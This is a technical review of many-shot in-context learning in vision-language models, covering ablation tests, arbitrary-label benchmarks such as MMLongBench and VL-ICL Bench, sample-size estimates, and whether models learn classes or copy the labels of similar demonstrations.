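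- **Arbitrary labels.** Each class gets a number or a made-up name, and the images keep their correct labels. Zero-shot accuracy is then 1/K, because nothing else in the prompt connects the labels with the images.
- **Captions.** A written description replaces each demonstration image.
- **A label list.** The prompt contains the demonstrated labels in their original order, as plain text, without images or questions.

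The table shows what should happen to the many-shot gain on a balanced test if one explanation accounts for the entire gain. Calibration has two rows because either the balanced labels or the images' appearance might remove the bias.

| Explanation | Blank images | Shuffled pairs | Arbitrary labels | Captions | Label list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying label frequencies | Accuracy is 1/K | Accuracy is 1/K | Accuracy is 1/K | Accuracy is 1/K | Accuracy is 1/K |
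| Copying the format | Gain remains | Gain remains | Accuracy is 1/K | Gain remains | Gain shrinks |
| Calibration from the labels | Gain remains | Gain remains | Accuracy is 1/K | Gain remains | Gain remains |
| Calibration from the look of the images | Gain disappears | Gain remains | Accuracy is 1/K | Gain mostly disappears | Gain disappears |
| Learning from image–label pairs | Gain disappears | Gain disappears, and accuracy may fall below zero-shot | Accuracy exceeds 1/K | Depends on the captions | Gain disappears |

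Blank images and shuffled pairs are most useful together. If accuracy still rises under both, the gain comes from the text. If it rises with shuffled pairs but not with blank images, the model uses the images to adjust to the domain and ignores which label belongs to which image. If it rises under neither, the pairing is probably responsible. Arbitrary labels give the clearest positive evidence, because calibration cannot help when the labels mean nothing to the model. However, success with arbitrary labels does not prove that the model learns the same way from real ones. None of these tests distinguishes a model that has learned a class from one that copies the label of the most similar demonstration.

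Replacing the demonstration images with captions gives the result that is hardest to interpret. A caption such as "a leaf with dark rings" may contain everything needed to learn the class, so accuracy could still rise even in a model that normally learns from the images. The useful measure is the difference between accuracy with images and accuracy with captions.

*TwinICL* (Xue, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison unusually cleanly. Its tasks apply a hidden rule to a row of shapes, such as naming the second of five, and each task has one version with pictures of the shapes and one with their names. With 16 demonstrations, six open models scored on average 20 points lower with pictures than with names. The models could therefore often work out a rule from text when they failed to work it out or apply it from images. However, the query changed format along with the demonstrations,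 and a gap remained even when Xue and colleagues stated the rule in the prompt, so part of the difficulty lies in applying a known rule to a picture. A test for text dominance would have to keep the query as an image and change only the demonstrations.

### Why shuffled labels can mislead

The best-known shuffling result comes from text models. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models, the largest of them GPT-3, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They replaced the correct labels in 16 demonstrations with random ones from the same set. Scores fell by only 2.6 points on average in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, and the loss was similarly small with 4 to 32 demonstrations. Even when every label was wrong, the models kept 92 to 100% of the gain from correctly labeled demonstrations in three of four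 combinations of model and task type.

In the same study, Min and colleagues replaced the demonstrated sentences with random ones from an unrelated source, and most scores fell by 3 to 16 points. The models were therefore using the sentences as well as the labels and the format, even though it hardly mattered which label went with which sentence. Similarly, a vision-language model might still depend on the demonstration images to learn what the domain looks like, even if shuffling the pairs does no harm.

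Shuffling can also miss an ability that the model does not need. Min and colleagues suggest that a model already associates a favourable review with the word "positive", so the demonstrations mainly tell it which task to perform. The same may be true of Gemini on Oxford Pets, where it named 85% of the breeds correctly without demonstrations. A model that already recognises a beagle is likely to name it correctly even if the prompt labels it a pug. That model might still be able to learn an unfamiliar breed from correctly labelled images, even if shuffling the pairs did not lower its accuracy.

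*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* disputes how far the original result generalises, mainly because averages over many datasets hide large differences. GPT-J's accuracy on a hate speech dataset differed by about 80 points between entirely correct and entirely wrong labels. Across 17 datasets, the study fitted a straight line to accuracy as the share of correct labels fell. In its own setup, accuracy fell by about 0.3 points on average for each percentage point of wrong labels, but the drop ranged from slightly below zero to 0.8 points. Min and colleagues also acknowledge differences between datasets, with a loss of nearly 14 points from random labels in their most extreme case.

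*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* found that correct labels became more important as the number of demonstrations rose from 1 to 16. If this continues, a test with 16 demonstrations will understate how much correct labels matter at 800. It also found that correct labels mattered less when the task description was more detailed, which may apply to the prompts of Jiang and colleagues because they repeat the full list of classes in every demonstration. Correct labels also mattered little on tasks the models could barely do. Shuffling the labels would probably change little on DrugOOD Assay, because Gemini gained almost nothing from correct ones.

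The same study proposes a useful way to express the result, as the share of the gain that depends on correct labels:

> (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with correct labels − zero-shot accuracy)

Suppose shuffling lowered Gemini's EuroSAT score from 74% to 55%. With a zero-shot score of 36%, the ratio would be (74 − 55) / (74 − 36), or 0.5, so half the gain would appear to depend on the pairing.

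The ratio can overstate the value of correct pairs, because wrong pairs lower accuracy rather than just failing to help, as swapped images did in the few-shot studies. When accuracy falls below the zero-shot score, the ratio exceeds 1, and the study caps it at 1. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* reports that the large version of the open model Qwen3-VL fell below its zero-shot score with 32 shuffled demonstrations. Using blank images instead of random labels gives a second estimate of the share, but a long row of blank images is unusual input and may lower accuracy for that reason alone.

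The number of classes also matters, because in a task with K classes, 1/K of random labels are still correct by chance. With two classes, half the pairs remain correct, so the prompt supports neither the true rule nor its reverse. Reversing every label is a more sensitive test for two-class tasks such as tumour detection. A model that learns from the pairs should learn the reversed rule and drop below 50%, while a model that ignores them should be unaffected.

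Min and colleagues also found that their models improved little after eight demonstrations, whether the labels were correct or random. They suggest that a few examples are enough to convey the format, the possible labels and the kind of input, and that more labelled data mainly helps models learn which label goes with which input. If so, Gemini's continued improvement over hundreds of demonstrations is a sign that it learns from the pairs, although a slowly fading bias would also produce late gains.

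### What researchers have tested so far

A limited search of the literature up to October 2026 found no study that blanked, swapped or shuffled demonstration images in a prompt with 100 or more demonstrations. Existing tests use 32 or fewer, and their results have become more mixed since the early studies of OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS.

*What do vision-language models see in the context?* (2025) supports text dominance. Most of the models it tested performed about as well with blacked-out demonstration images as with the originals, and two versions of InstructBLIP wrote better captions with the black images on two datasets. By contrast, *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* reports a counting task on which accuracy rose from 32.1% with no demonstrations to 54.4% with 16 intact ones. When blank images of the same size replaced the originals, accuracy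 was 28.4%, so the text and length of the prompt cannot explain the gain.

*Watch and Learn* (2026) shows that shuffling can detect when a model relies on the pairing of images and answers. The study trained models on visual tasks whose text does not reveal the rule, so the models had to infer it from the demonstrations. After training, shuffling the answers or the images lowered accuracy by 33 to 52 points, and removing the demonstrations lowered it by 42 to 63. The untrained model lost much less, perhaps partly because its accuracy was lower to begin with.

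By contrast, random labels lowered the score of MetaICL, a text model that Min and colleagues tested, by less than one point, even though it had also been specially trained for in-context learning. Min and colleagues suspect that such training encourages a model to use the easiest information available. *Watch and Learn* fits this idea, since its training removed the easy textual information, and stating the rule in the training text greatly reduced the benefit. Whether a model uses demonstration images may thus depend more on its training than on the number of demonstrations. Separating these two effects would require testing the same model at several prompt sizes.

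### How many test images the comparison needs

The two prompts in a comparison should use the same test images, because only the queries on which they differ then matter. Let d be the share of queries that one prompt gets right and the other gets wrong, and δ the difference in accuracy. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of test images is approximately

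> n = (1.96 · √d + 0.84 · √(d − δ²))² / δ²

If both prompts are tested on the same images, detecting a 5-point difference in accuracy takes about 310 images when only one prompt leads to a correct answer on 10% of them, 630 when that happens on 20%, and 940 when it happens on 30%. With separate test images for each prompt, and accuracies of 70% and 75%, it would take about 1,250 images per prompt.

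Most of Jiang and colleagues' test sets are too small for this. If the prompts' results differ on 20% of queries, only Oxford Pets and DTD are large enough. The 120 images in FIVES are enough to detect only differences of about 11 points or more. That is enough to tell whether most of Gemini's 29-point gain on FIVES disappears with blank images, but not to measure precisely how much of the gain depends on the images.

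These figures assume that each query is independent. Fifty queries in one request share a prompt, so their errors may be correlated, and a batched test needs more test images or should use single queries instead. Researchers should also repeat the comparison with several random draws of demonstrations (Min and colleagues used five), since one unlucky shuffle could affect every answer. At the 2024 price of about four cents per batched query with 810 demonstrations, running 630 queries with the intact prompt and all five altered versions would cost roughly $150 per draw.

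## Can models classify images when the labels are arbitrary numbers?

The strongest models can. In the many-shot part of *MMLongBench*, which compares 46 long-context models, GPT-4o classified 88.4% of the test images correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94.2%, against 2% by chance, with 50 classes labelled only by numbers and several hundred demonstrations in the prompt. These scores are strong evidence against text dominance in long prompts, because a model can learn what a label such as "17" stands for only from the demonstration images. They are weaker evidence that the models learned new visual categories, since a model may already recognise the cars or dishes and learn only which number goes with which.

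### The test and the scores

The images come from four public datasets: Stanford Cars (car models), Food101 (dishes), SUN397 (scene types) and iNat2021 (species). The longest prompts use 50 randomly chosen classes. For iNat2021, each prompt contains either 50 bird species or 50 plant species, so telling a bird from a plant does not help.

Each class gets a random whole number from 0 to 49. Each demonstration is an image and its number, with no question or class name. The instruction mentions only "entities" and tells the model to use the mapping in the examples. The demonstrations come in rounds, each with one image per class in random order. Every number appears equally often, except that the last round may stop early to fit the length limit.

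A 128K-token prompt holds 433 images on average for Food101 and 657 for SUN397, or about 9 to 13 per class. The scores below are averages over the four datasets, with 100 test images from each.

| Model | 8K, 5 classes | 16K, 10 classes | 32K, 20 classes | 64K, 40 classes | 128K, 50 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 | 95.0 | 94.2 |
| GPT-4o | 99.0 | 98.2 | 96.0 | 92.4 | 88.4 |
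| Qwen2-VL-72B | 98.5 | 94.5 | 91.0 | 80.8 | 80.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.0 | 94.8 | 93.5 | 83.8 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98.5 | 95.5 | 92.8 | 74.2 | 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95.6 | 91.5 | 78.5 | 57.2 | 46.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97.6 | 87.2 | 75.0 | 61.8 | 8.5 |
| Chance | 20.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

All but the first two are open models. With 400 test images, the standard error is about 1.6 points for GPT-4o at 128K and 2.5 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Even InternVL3-8B, at 8.5%, scored well above chance, since guessing would rarely score more than 4%. Most of its correct answers came from Food101, where it scored 20%.

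### Why the text cannot produce these scores

When labels are arbitrary, a model that copies only the label frequencies or the answer format scores at chance, which is 2% here. Repeating the most recent label or choosing the one missing from the last round does no better.

No strategy that ignores the demonstration images can beat 2% accuracy on average. If we blanked those images and left the query visible, the model might still recognize a plate of sushi in the query. But the benchmark assigned the numbers at random, so the remaining text would make sushi equally likely to be 3, 17 or 42. To beat 2%, the model must use the demonstration images together with the numbers beside them. Random numbers therefore serve the same purpose here as a test with blanked images.

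Calibration, such as reducing a bias toward answering "7", can still raise the score, but only if the model has some evidence for the right number. All of that evidence comes from the demonstration images.

Memorisation of the number assignments is unlikely to explain the scores, because the model versions tested came out before the benchmark did. Memorisation is a greater concern for later models, since the data are now public.

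### What the fall from 8K to 128K means

Every model in the table does worse as the prompt gets longer, but the number of classes also grows, from 5 at 8K to 50 at 128K, so the decline is not necessarily a failure to cope with long prompts. The number of demonstrations per class changes much less: it is 5 to 8 up to 64K and 9 to 13 at 128K. The rows therefore do not show what happens when a model receives more demonstrations of the same classes.

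A rough calculation helps to separate the effect of more classes from the effect of length. Suppose each wrong class has the same small chance e of looking like a better match for the query than the right class, independently of the others. With K classes there are K − 1 wrong ones, so accuracy is (1 − e) raised to the power K − 1. If a is the accuracy with five classes, this gives

> accuracy(K) = a^((K − 1)/4)

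For GPT-4o, a is 0.99, so the prediction for 50 classes is 0.99 to the power 12.25, or 88.4%. The table compares such predictions with the measured scores.

| Model | 32K predicted | 32K measured | 64K predicted | 64K measured | 128K predicted | 128K measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.6 | 97.2 | 95.2 | 95.0 | 94.0 | 94.2 |
| GPT-4o | 95.3 | 96.0 | 90.7 | 92.4 | 88.4 | 88.4 |
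| Gemma 3 27B | 90.8 | 93.5 | 82.1 | 83.8 | 78.1 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 93.1 | 92.8 | 86.3 | 74.2 | 83.1 | 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.8 | 78.5 | 64.5 | 57.2 | 57.6 | 46.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 89.1 | 75.0 | 78.9 | 61.8 | 74.3 | 8.5 |

The additional classes are enough to explain the whole fall for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prediction matches GPT-4o's 128K score exactly, but this is partly luck. If the model's 8K score had been half a point higher or lower, which is within chance error, the prediction would have been 94% or 83%. The formula also doesn't account for some classes resembling each other more than others. Still, the scores are not evidence that longer prompts made these two models worse at using the demonstrations.

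The Qwen2.5-VL models stay close to the prediction up to 32K tokens, the longest context they were trained on, but fall 7 to 12 points below the prediction at longer lengths. *MMLongBench* also tests YaRN, a method that rescales a model's position information so that it can handle longer input without further training. At 128K, YaRN raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 46.2% to 51.5% but lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's score from 73.0% to 68.0%, so it does not reliably fix the shortfall.

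InternVL3-8B has the same training length but falls behind earlier, and it collapses between 64K and 128K tokens. Over the same doubling, it lost only about 4 points on questions answered from Wikipedia passages and 6 on questions about long documents. The document prompts contain at most about 135 images on average, while the classification prompts contain more than 430, so this model may have more trouble with the number of images than with the number of tokens.

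The scores also give little evidence about whether 13 demonstrations per class are better than 7. Between 64K and 128K, the number of demonstrations per class rose by more than half, yet GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 4 points, slightly more than the formula predicts from the added classes. The test shows that a model can keep track of 50 pairings across hundreds of images, but not that it keeps improving as each class gets more examples.

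### A smaller test with invented names

Zong, Bohdal and Hospedales (2024), in *VL-ICL Bench*, used the same idea with made-up words. They were dissatisfied with visual question answering and captioning as tests of in-context learning because they suspected that demonstrations mainly taught the model the preferred style of answer. When they rescored answers and captions from three common benchmarks by meaning rather than exact wording, almost all of the benefit of the demonstrations disappeared, which supports their suspicion for those tasks.

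In open-ended MiniImageNet, one of Zong and colleagues' replacement tasks, the prompt shows images of two kinds of object under invented names such as "dax" and "perpo", and the model must name the object in a new image. Every model scored zero without demonstrations because it could not know the invented names. Zong and colleagues also ran a version with the real names. The table gives each model's best score at any number of demonstrations.

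| Model | Invented names, best | Real names, zero-shot | Real names, best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 78.0 | 48.0 | 90.0 |
| IDEFICS-80B | 62.5 | 30.5 | 94.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 58.0 | 32.2 | 88.3 |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 50.3 | 20.0 | 67.0 |
| Otter | 28.5 | 13.0 | 61.0 |

Once the demonstrations contain two names, a model that repeats one of them at random is right about half the time, so the proper baseline is close to 50%. Zong and colleagues put the chance rate at effectively zero because the model has to produce the name itself instead of choosing from a list, but that rate applies only to the zero-shot prompt. Several of the models are not far above 50%. IDEFICS-80B reached 62.5% and OpenFlamingo-9B 58.2%. With 200 test images, the standard error is up to about 3.5 points, and picking the best prompt size biases the scores upward somewhat.

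The same baseline changes the meaning of their results with SelfExtend, which, like YaRN, lengthens the usable context without training. With SelfExtend, the scores of two open models rose, LLaVA-Next-7B from 37.2% to 51.0% and VILA-7B from 38.2% to 54.0%. Both ended up about where random repetition would put them, so they may simply have become more likely to answer with one of the two names, rather than better at learning.

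The results are much clearer for the open model LLaVA-OneVision-72B, which reached 98.7%, and GPT-4V, which reached 78.0%. Both scores are far above 50%, so these models must have used the demonstration images. However, the task is much easier than the one with 50 numbers because a model needs to remember only one distinction.

### Could the models be naming the images silently?

The number labels in *MMLongBench* only partly serve their stated purpose, which is to make models learn new tasks instead of relying on what they learned in training. A model does have to learn which number goes with each class, but the classes are ordinary cars, foods, scenes and species, and a large model has probably seen most of them before.

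A model could therefore solve the task as follows:

1. It recognises a demonstration image as, say, a Volvo estate, and links that concept with the number 17.
2. It does the same for the other demonstrations, which gives it a table of concepts and numbers.
3. It recognises the query as a Volvo estate and answers "17".

This process counts as using the demonstration images, because swapping them would make the table wrong. But the model would have learned nothing about what a Volvo looks like. Success of this kind is little reassurance to someone who wants to teach a model to recognise a disease missing from its training.

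Even a model that recognises the objects does not always name them silently. IDEFICS-80B scored 94.7% on MiniImageNet with real names and 62.5% with invented ones. It could evidently tell the objects apart, but it often failed to connect them with the new words. This may be because IDEFICS uses masked cross-attention, which gives the query only indirect access to the demonstration images.

A simple estimate shows how good a model would have to be at naming. Let r be the share of images that it names correctly, and m the number of demonstrations per class. If the errors are independent and a wrong name never helps, silent naming succeeds when the model correctly names the query and at least one demonstration of the same class:

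> accuracy = r · (1 − (1 − r)^m)

With r at 0.7 and 11 demonstrations per class, the second factor is almost exactly 1, so accuracy is 70%. Correctly named demonstrations can compensate for misnamed ones, but not for a misnamed query. To reach 94.2% this way, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have to name about 94% of the query images correctly, including car models and species of birds and plants.

This is plausible for a strong model and easy to check. Researchers could show the model the same test images without demonstrations and ask it to choose from the 50 real names. If it named only 75% correctly but reached 94% with numbers, it would probably be using visual information that its names do not capture. The check is imperfect because a model can learn the right number from a wrong name if it uses that name consistently. For example, a model that mistakes every Audi A4 for an Audi S4 can still learn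 the A4's number, as long as the S4 is not among the classes. A better check would measure how often the model gives the right number for images that it misnames inconsistently.

The published scores for individual datasets suggest that existing knowledge matters a great deal. At 128K, Gemma 3 27B and InternVL3-38B had similar accuracy on dishes (83% and 77%) and scenes (80% and 79%). Gemma did much better on cars (88% against 42%), but InternVL led on birds and plants (63% against 44%). These gaps are far larger than chance error with 100 test images. Each model probably did well on the categories its training had prepared it to distinguish. If the models differed mainly in a general ability to learn from labelled images, the better one should have led on cars as well as on birds and plants.

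But the dataset scores do not prove that the models use names, because a model could get the same scores by matching images directly on visual features. A vision encoder can represent the shape of a headlight, for example, without encoding the car's name.

Two further tests could help separate them. Researchers could replace the demonstration images with their written class names, so that the prompt pairs "Volvo estate" with 17, and keep the query as an image. If accuracy stayed the same, the demonstration images would be adding nothing beyond the class names. Researchers could also use classes that no model can have a name for, such as computer-generated objects or newly described species. Good performance on these classes would be direct evidence that a model had learned a visual category from the prompt.

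### Why the open models succeeded here

Many open models did well in these tests, although the 2024 study of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro found no gain for Llama 3.2-Vision or InternLM-XComposer2.5. InternLM-XComposer2.5 reached 91.0% in the test with invented names, so it can learn from image–label pairs, at least with two classes and much shorter prompts.

The difference in labels probably explains part of the conflict, because the 2024 prompts listed the real class names, which left the demonstrations less to add. With invented names, a model can succeed only by using the demonstrations. A flat curve with familiar labels is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot learn from images. Prompt length may explain the rest, because InternLM-XComposer2.5 might learn from a few images but fail with hundreds.

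Length is an even more likely problem for Llama 3.2-Vision. The model uses roughly 6,400 tokens per image, compared with about 230 by *MMLongBench*'s own count, so the benchmark's longest classification prompts would come to about 3.6 million tokens instead of 128K. *MMLongBench* excludes the model because inputs that long did not fit on the available hardware. Llama's failure to improve in the 2024 study is therefore weak evidence about open models that use fewer tokens per image.

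Neither size nor age reliably predicts which open models succeed. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 41.2% at 128K, below the 46.2% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the older Qwen2-VL-72B beat Qwen2.5-VL-72B by almost eight points. Some small models fell almost to chance. Ovis2-8B scored 94.5% with five classes at 8K but only 7.8% with 20 classes at 32K, where chance is 5%.

### Would longer training help?

Training on longer prompts might recover the accuracy that some open models lose beyond 32K tokens. In *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) extended Qwen2.5-VL-7B's context from 32K to 128K by training it on another five billion tokens, mostly questions about long documents. Its average score on such questions at 64K and 128K rose from 50.6% to 57.7%. It also improved at finding information in web pages and understanding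 long videos, which the added training did not include.

It is less clear that classification would improve as well. Across the 46 models in *MMLongBench*, many-shot scores correlate only weakly with scores on the other kinds of task. GPT-4o, for example, scored 88.4% on classification at 128K, but only 64% when it had to find a particular image in an album of about 370 photographs, where guessing gives 50%. The classification prompts contain around 11 images of each class, so a model can overlook most of them and still find the right number, whereas the album task depends on finding a single photograph.

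The model trained by Wang and colleagues would make a good test case. Before the added training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 46.2% on classification at 128K, below the 57.6% estimated from the number of classes alone. If the trained model scored close to 57.6%, unfamiliar length would be the likely cause of the original shortfall. If it stayed near 46%, the cause would more likely be difficulty handling hundreds of separate images.

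The 50-class test is now too easy for the strongest models. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from March 2025 scored 94.2%, and Google has since released several newer models. A test of current models would need a new random assignment of numbers, and either more classes or classes the models have never seen.

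## Do models learn the classes or copy the label of a similar example?

In image classification, copying labels from similar examples accounts for most of the gain when the prompt is filled with examples that resemble the query. It is still unclear whether models learn the classes or copy labels when given long prompts of randomly chosen images, although studies of text models suggest that much of the gain from such prompts comes from looking up similar examples.

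In the leaf prompt, a model that has learned the class can recognise early blight on a tomato variety that none of the demonstrations show, but a model that copies the label of a similar example will fail on a leaf that doesn't resemble any of the demonstrations.

### Three ways to copy

A model can repeat the label of the latest demonstration, repeat the most common label, or give the query the label of the demonstration whose image looks most like the query image. Only the third strategy, called nearest-neighbour copying, uses the demonstration images. It can score far above chance, even when the labels are arbitrary numbers. The other two score at chance on a balanced test when the demonstrations are balanced and in random order.

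Learning the classes is harder to distinguish from copying a label when a retrieval program picks demonstrations that resemble the query. The most common label among them is then usually correct, and so is the last label if the closest match comes last. Because the program has already done the visual matching, the model can succeed by reading the labels alone.

### Why more examples help a copier

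A similarity-weighted vote makes nearest-neighbour copying precise. Each demonstration votes for its own label, and the label with the highest total wins:

> score of a label = sum of exp(−β(1 − s)) over the demonstrations that carry it

Here s is the similarity between a demonstration image and the query, where 1 is a perfect match, and β sets how strongly close matches outweigh distant ones. The table takes a leaf with early blight as the query and uses made-up similarities and a β of 10.

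| Demonstration | Similarity to the query | Weight of its vote |
|---|---|---|
| Early blight, leaf 1 | 0.60 | 0.018 |
| Late blight, leaf 1 | 0.70 | 0.050 |
| Healthy, leaf 1 | 0.40 | 0.002 |
| Early blight, leaf 2 | 0.90 | 0.368 |
| Late blight, leaf 2 | 0.65 | 0.030 |
| Healthy, leaf 2 | 0.45 | 0.004 |

With only the top three demonstrations, late blight scores highest, so the answer is wrong. Early blight scores higher when all six are used, 0.386 to 0.080, because one of the added leaves happens to be a close match.

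The same effect can last for hundreds of demonstrations. Suppose there are ten classes, each with 20 equally common looks. A model that only copies labels answers correctly if the prompt includes an example of the correct class with the same look as the query, and guesses otherwise. Its accuracy is about 15% with one demonstration per class, 30% with five, 75% with 25 and 99% with 100. If some looks were common and others rare, accuracy would start rising earlier and keep rising for longer, much like Gemini 1.5 Pro's log-linear curves.

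*Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) found the same pattern with real image features. It classified images by a vote among their nearest neighbours, using features from the SigLIP 2 encoder, and accuracy kept rising until the vote used every available image. A long rise in accuracy is therefore not evidence that a model has learned a class.

### Prompts built from similar examples

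Bertini Baldassini and colleagues compared IDEFICS-9B with a vote over the same retrieved demonstrations. CLIP measured the similarities. Their vote weighted close matches only slightly more than distant ones (similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 give weights about 10% apart), so it was nearly a plain majority vote. These are the scores with 16 demonstrations:

| Dataset | IDEFICS, random demonstrations | IDEFICS, similar demonstrations | Vote over the similar demonstrations |
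|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 49.7 | 75.7 | 81.2 |
| ImageNet | 23.9 | 75.2 | 79.5 |
| Hateful Memes | 52.0 | 63.4 | 62.4 |
| Rendered SST-2 | 57.6 | 82.8 | 83.0 |
| OK-VQA | 42.6 | 46.9 | 15.1 |
| COCO captions | 103.7 | 106.4 | 59.0 |

In classification (the top four rows), the 9-billion-parameter model did no better than the vote, and it did worse on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. (Rendered SST-2 asks whether the sentiment of a sentence shown as a picture is positive.) A vote works poorly for captions and most open questions because the right answer rarely appears word for word in the prompt, so the model must be doing something else on those tasks.

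On CIFAR-100, IDEFICS still scored 72.1% when random images replaced those in the retrieved demonstrations but the labels stayed the same. When random labels replaced the retrieved ones and the images stayed the same, it scored 2.1%, close to the 1% expected by chance. A model that copied the label of the most similar image would have failed in both cases. IDEFICS failed only when the labels were wrong, as a model would if it mostly repeated the most common label.

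The order of the demonstrations also mattered. Bertini Baldassini and colleagues normally put the most similar one last. Reversing the order lowered scores by 2 points on CIFAR-100 and 3 on ImageNet, but by 15 on Rendered SST-2. In visual question answering, the model repeated the last demonstrated answer in 12% of cases, excluding yes/no answers. In captioning, it did so in 24% of cases with four demonstrations and 4% with 32. Exact copies were extremely rare with random demonstrations, so recency is unlikely to explain the gains in many-shot prompts with random examples.

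One of their tests comes close to isolating nearest-neighbour copying. They retrieved equal numbers of similar demonstrations from both classes, so picking the most common label could not help. With 32 demonstrations, IDEFICS scored 80.3% on Rendered SST-2, against 58.9% with balanced random ones. On Hateful Memes, the advantage was under 3 points. The model may have compared the images itself, or it may have repeated the last label, since the closest match again came last. The reversal test suggests that it often repeats the last label on Rendered SST-2. Shuffling the balanced demonstrations would have separated the two explanations.

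### Do newer models still copy?

In *Mimicking or Reasoning*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) took demonstrations from a different dataset than the query but kept the type of task the same. They reasoned that a model that had learned how to do the task should still benefit. OpenFlamingo's accuracy on visual questions rose steadily with demonstrations from the same dataset, but barely rose, and sometimes fell, with demonstrations from another. Choosing similar demonstrations worked better than choosing random ones when they came from the same dataset, but worse when they came from a different one.

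Huang and colleagues attribute much of this to answer format, because their scoring program marked correct answers wrong if the wording differed from the reference. Their later tests, which used up to eight demonstrations and included newer models, support this explanation. Llama 3.2-Vision gained 21 and 24 points on two datasets scored by matching text, but at most 1.3 points on three where a language model judged the answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash, answering directly, gained 10 points on OK-VQA, which is scored by matching text, and less than 2 on each of the other four datasets.

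Huang and colleagues conclude that current models do not make effective use of demonstrations. That conclusion is too broad for the question here, because their test questions can be answered without any examples, and a model can learn little about the next question from a few solved ones. They themselves separate such tasks from those that only the demonstrations define, such as naming objects with invented words. Classification also differs from their test questions because one labelled leaf directly helps a model judge another.

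Cancer pathology offers a better test. In *In-context learning enables multimodal large language models to classify cancer pathology images* (2024), Ferber, Wölflein and colleagues gave GPT-4V up to ten tissue images per class, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the query. They measured similarity with Phikon, an encoder trained on tissue images. With ten images per class, using similar examples instead of random ones raised accuracy from 73.3% to 83.4% on MHIST, a set of colon polyp images, and from 75.0% to 88.3% on PatchCamelyon, which tests detection of breast cancer in lymph nodes.

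Each class supplied the same number of examples, so neither repeating the most common label nor calibration from balanced labels can explain why similar examples worked better. GPT-4V probably compared the images. A bias toward the most recent examples could still have contributed if the closest matches came last. With 60 test images per dataset, the differences amount to about six and eight images.

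Ferber and colleagues also ran a nearest-neighbour classifier on Phikon's features, and it beat GPT-4V by 10 points on MHIST. But the classifier could search the whole training set, while GPT-4V received 20 images. A vote over the labels of those 20 images would have shown whether GPT-4V added anything to Phikon's selection of images. The same question arises for *In-Context Learning for Wound Classification with Small Multimodal Language Models*, where CLIP picks the support images most similar to the query before they are passed to the language model.

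### What long text prompts suggest

Text models reached hundreds of demonstrations before multimodal models did, and researchers studying them asked whether examples can override what a label normally means. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) tested this by flipping the labels in the demonstrations, so that positive examples were labeled negative and vice versa. Large models followed the flipped labels, so their accuracy against the original labels fell below chance, while the accuracy of small models hardly changed.

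In a 2024 study of many-shot prompting with Gemini 1.5, Agarwal and colleagues used a financial sentiment task with flipped labels. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) repeated the task with another language model, which needed substantially more demonstrations to adopt the flipped labels than to adopt a persona. However, long prompts do not guarantee success. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), a model that relied on prompting alone struggled with flipped answers to a navigation puzzle, and fine-tuning worked much better.

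Even a model that follows flipped labels has not necessarily learned a rule, because a nearest-neighbour copier would flip its answers too.

*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) addressed copying more directly, testing open models on five text classification datasets with up to about 2,000 demonstrations. For one version of Llama 2, going from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations added 36.8 points on average. Retrieving demonstrations that shared words with the query helped a lot in short prompts but little in long ones. On Banking-77, which sorts customers' questions into 77 types, its advantage over random selection fell from 51.5 points with one demonstration to 4.9 with 1,500.

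Their explanation is that a long random prompt already contains the similar examples, and the model finds them through attention. They tested this by limiting which demonstrations could exchange information, while still letting the query attend to all of them. Blocks of 50 demonstrations were enough to recover 95% of normal performance on Banking-77. If the model needed to combine the whole set into a detailed representation of each class before seeing the query, this restriction should have lowered performance much more.

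The case for pure lookup has weaknesses. Each block could also attend to the first block and two nearby ones, so a demonstration could draw on up to 199 others. Performance fell close to zero with blocks of fewer than ten demonstrations, which is odd if the model looks up each example separately. On another dataset, grouping the demonstrations by label cut accuracy by 25.7 points, although the same examples were available to look up. Bertsch and colleagues take this as a sign that examples need neighbours with different labels. Restricting attention to blocks also does not rule out that the model answers the query by combining weak evidence from hundreds of examples instead of finding one close match.

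Other results on example selection are mixed. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) found no significant benefit from elaborate selection across 18 text datasets. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that adding a few similar demonstrations to a much larger random set improved results. The second finding is consistent with models copying the label of a similar example, if the random set sometimes lacks a close match.

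### Do image demonstrations need to interact?

*Parallel In-context Learning for Large Vision Language Models* (Yamaguchi, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2026) splits image demonstrations into chunks and has the model answer the query once per chunk, so demonstrations in different chunks never interact. The method adds up the model's scores for each possible next word, giving more weight to chunks that resemble the query.

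On a test of learning a task from 32 demonstrations, the open model LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 58.9% with all the demonstrations in a single prompt and 63.4% with them split into two chunks. InternVL3.5-8B rose from 76.6% to 81.9% with the same change. The models evidently did not need to process all 32 together, which is what we would expect if they were copying the label of the most similar example.

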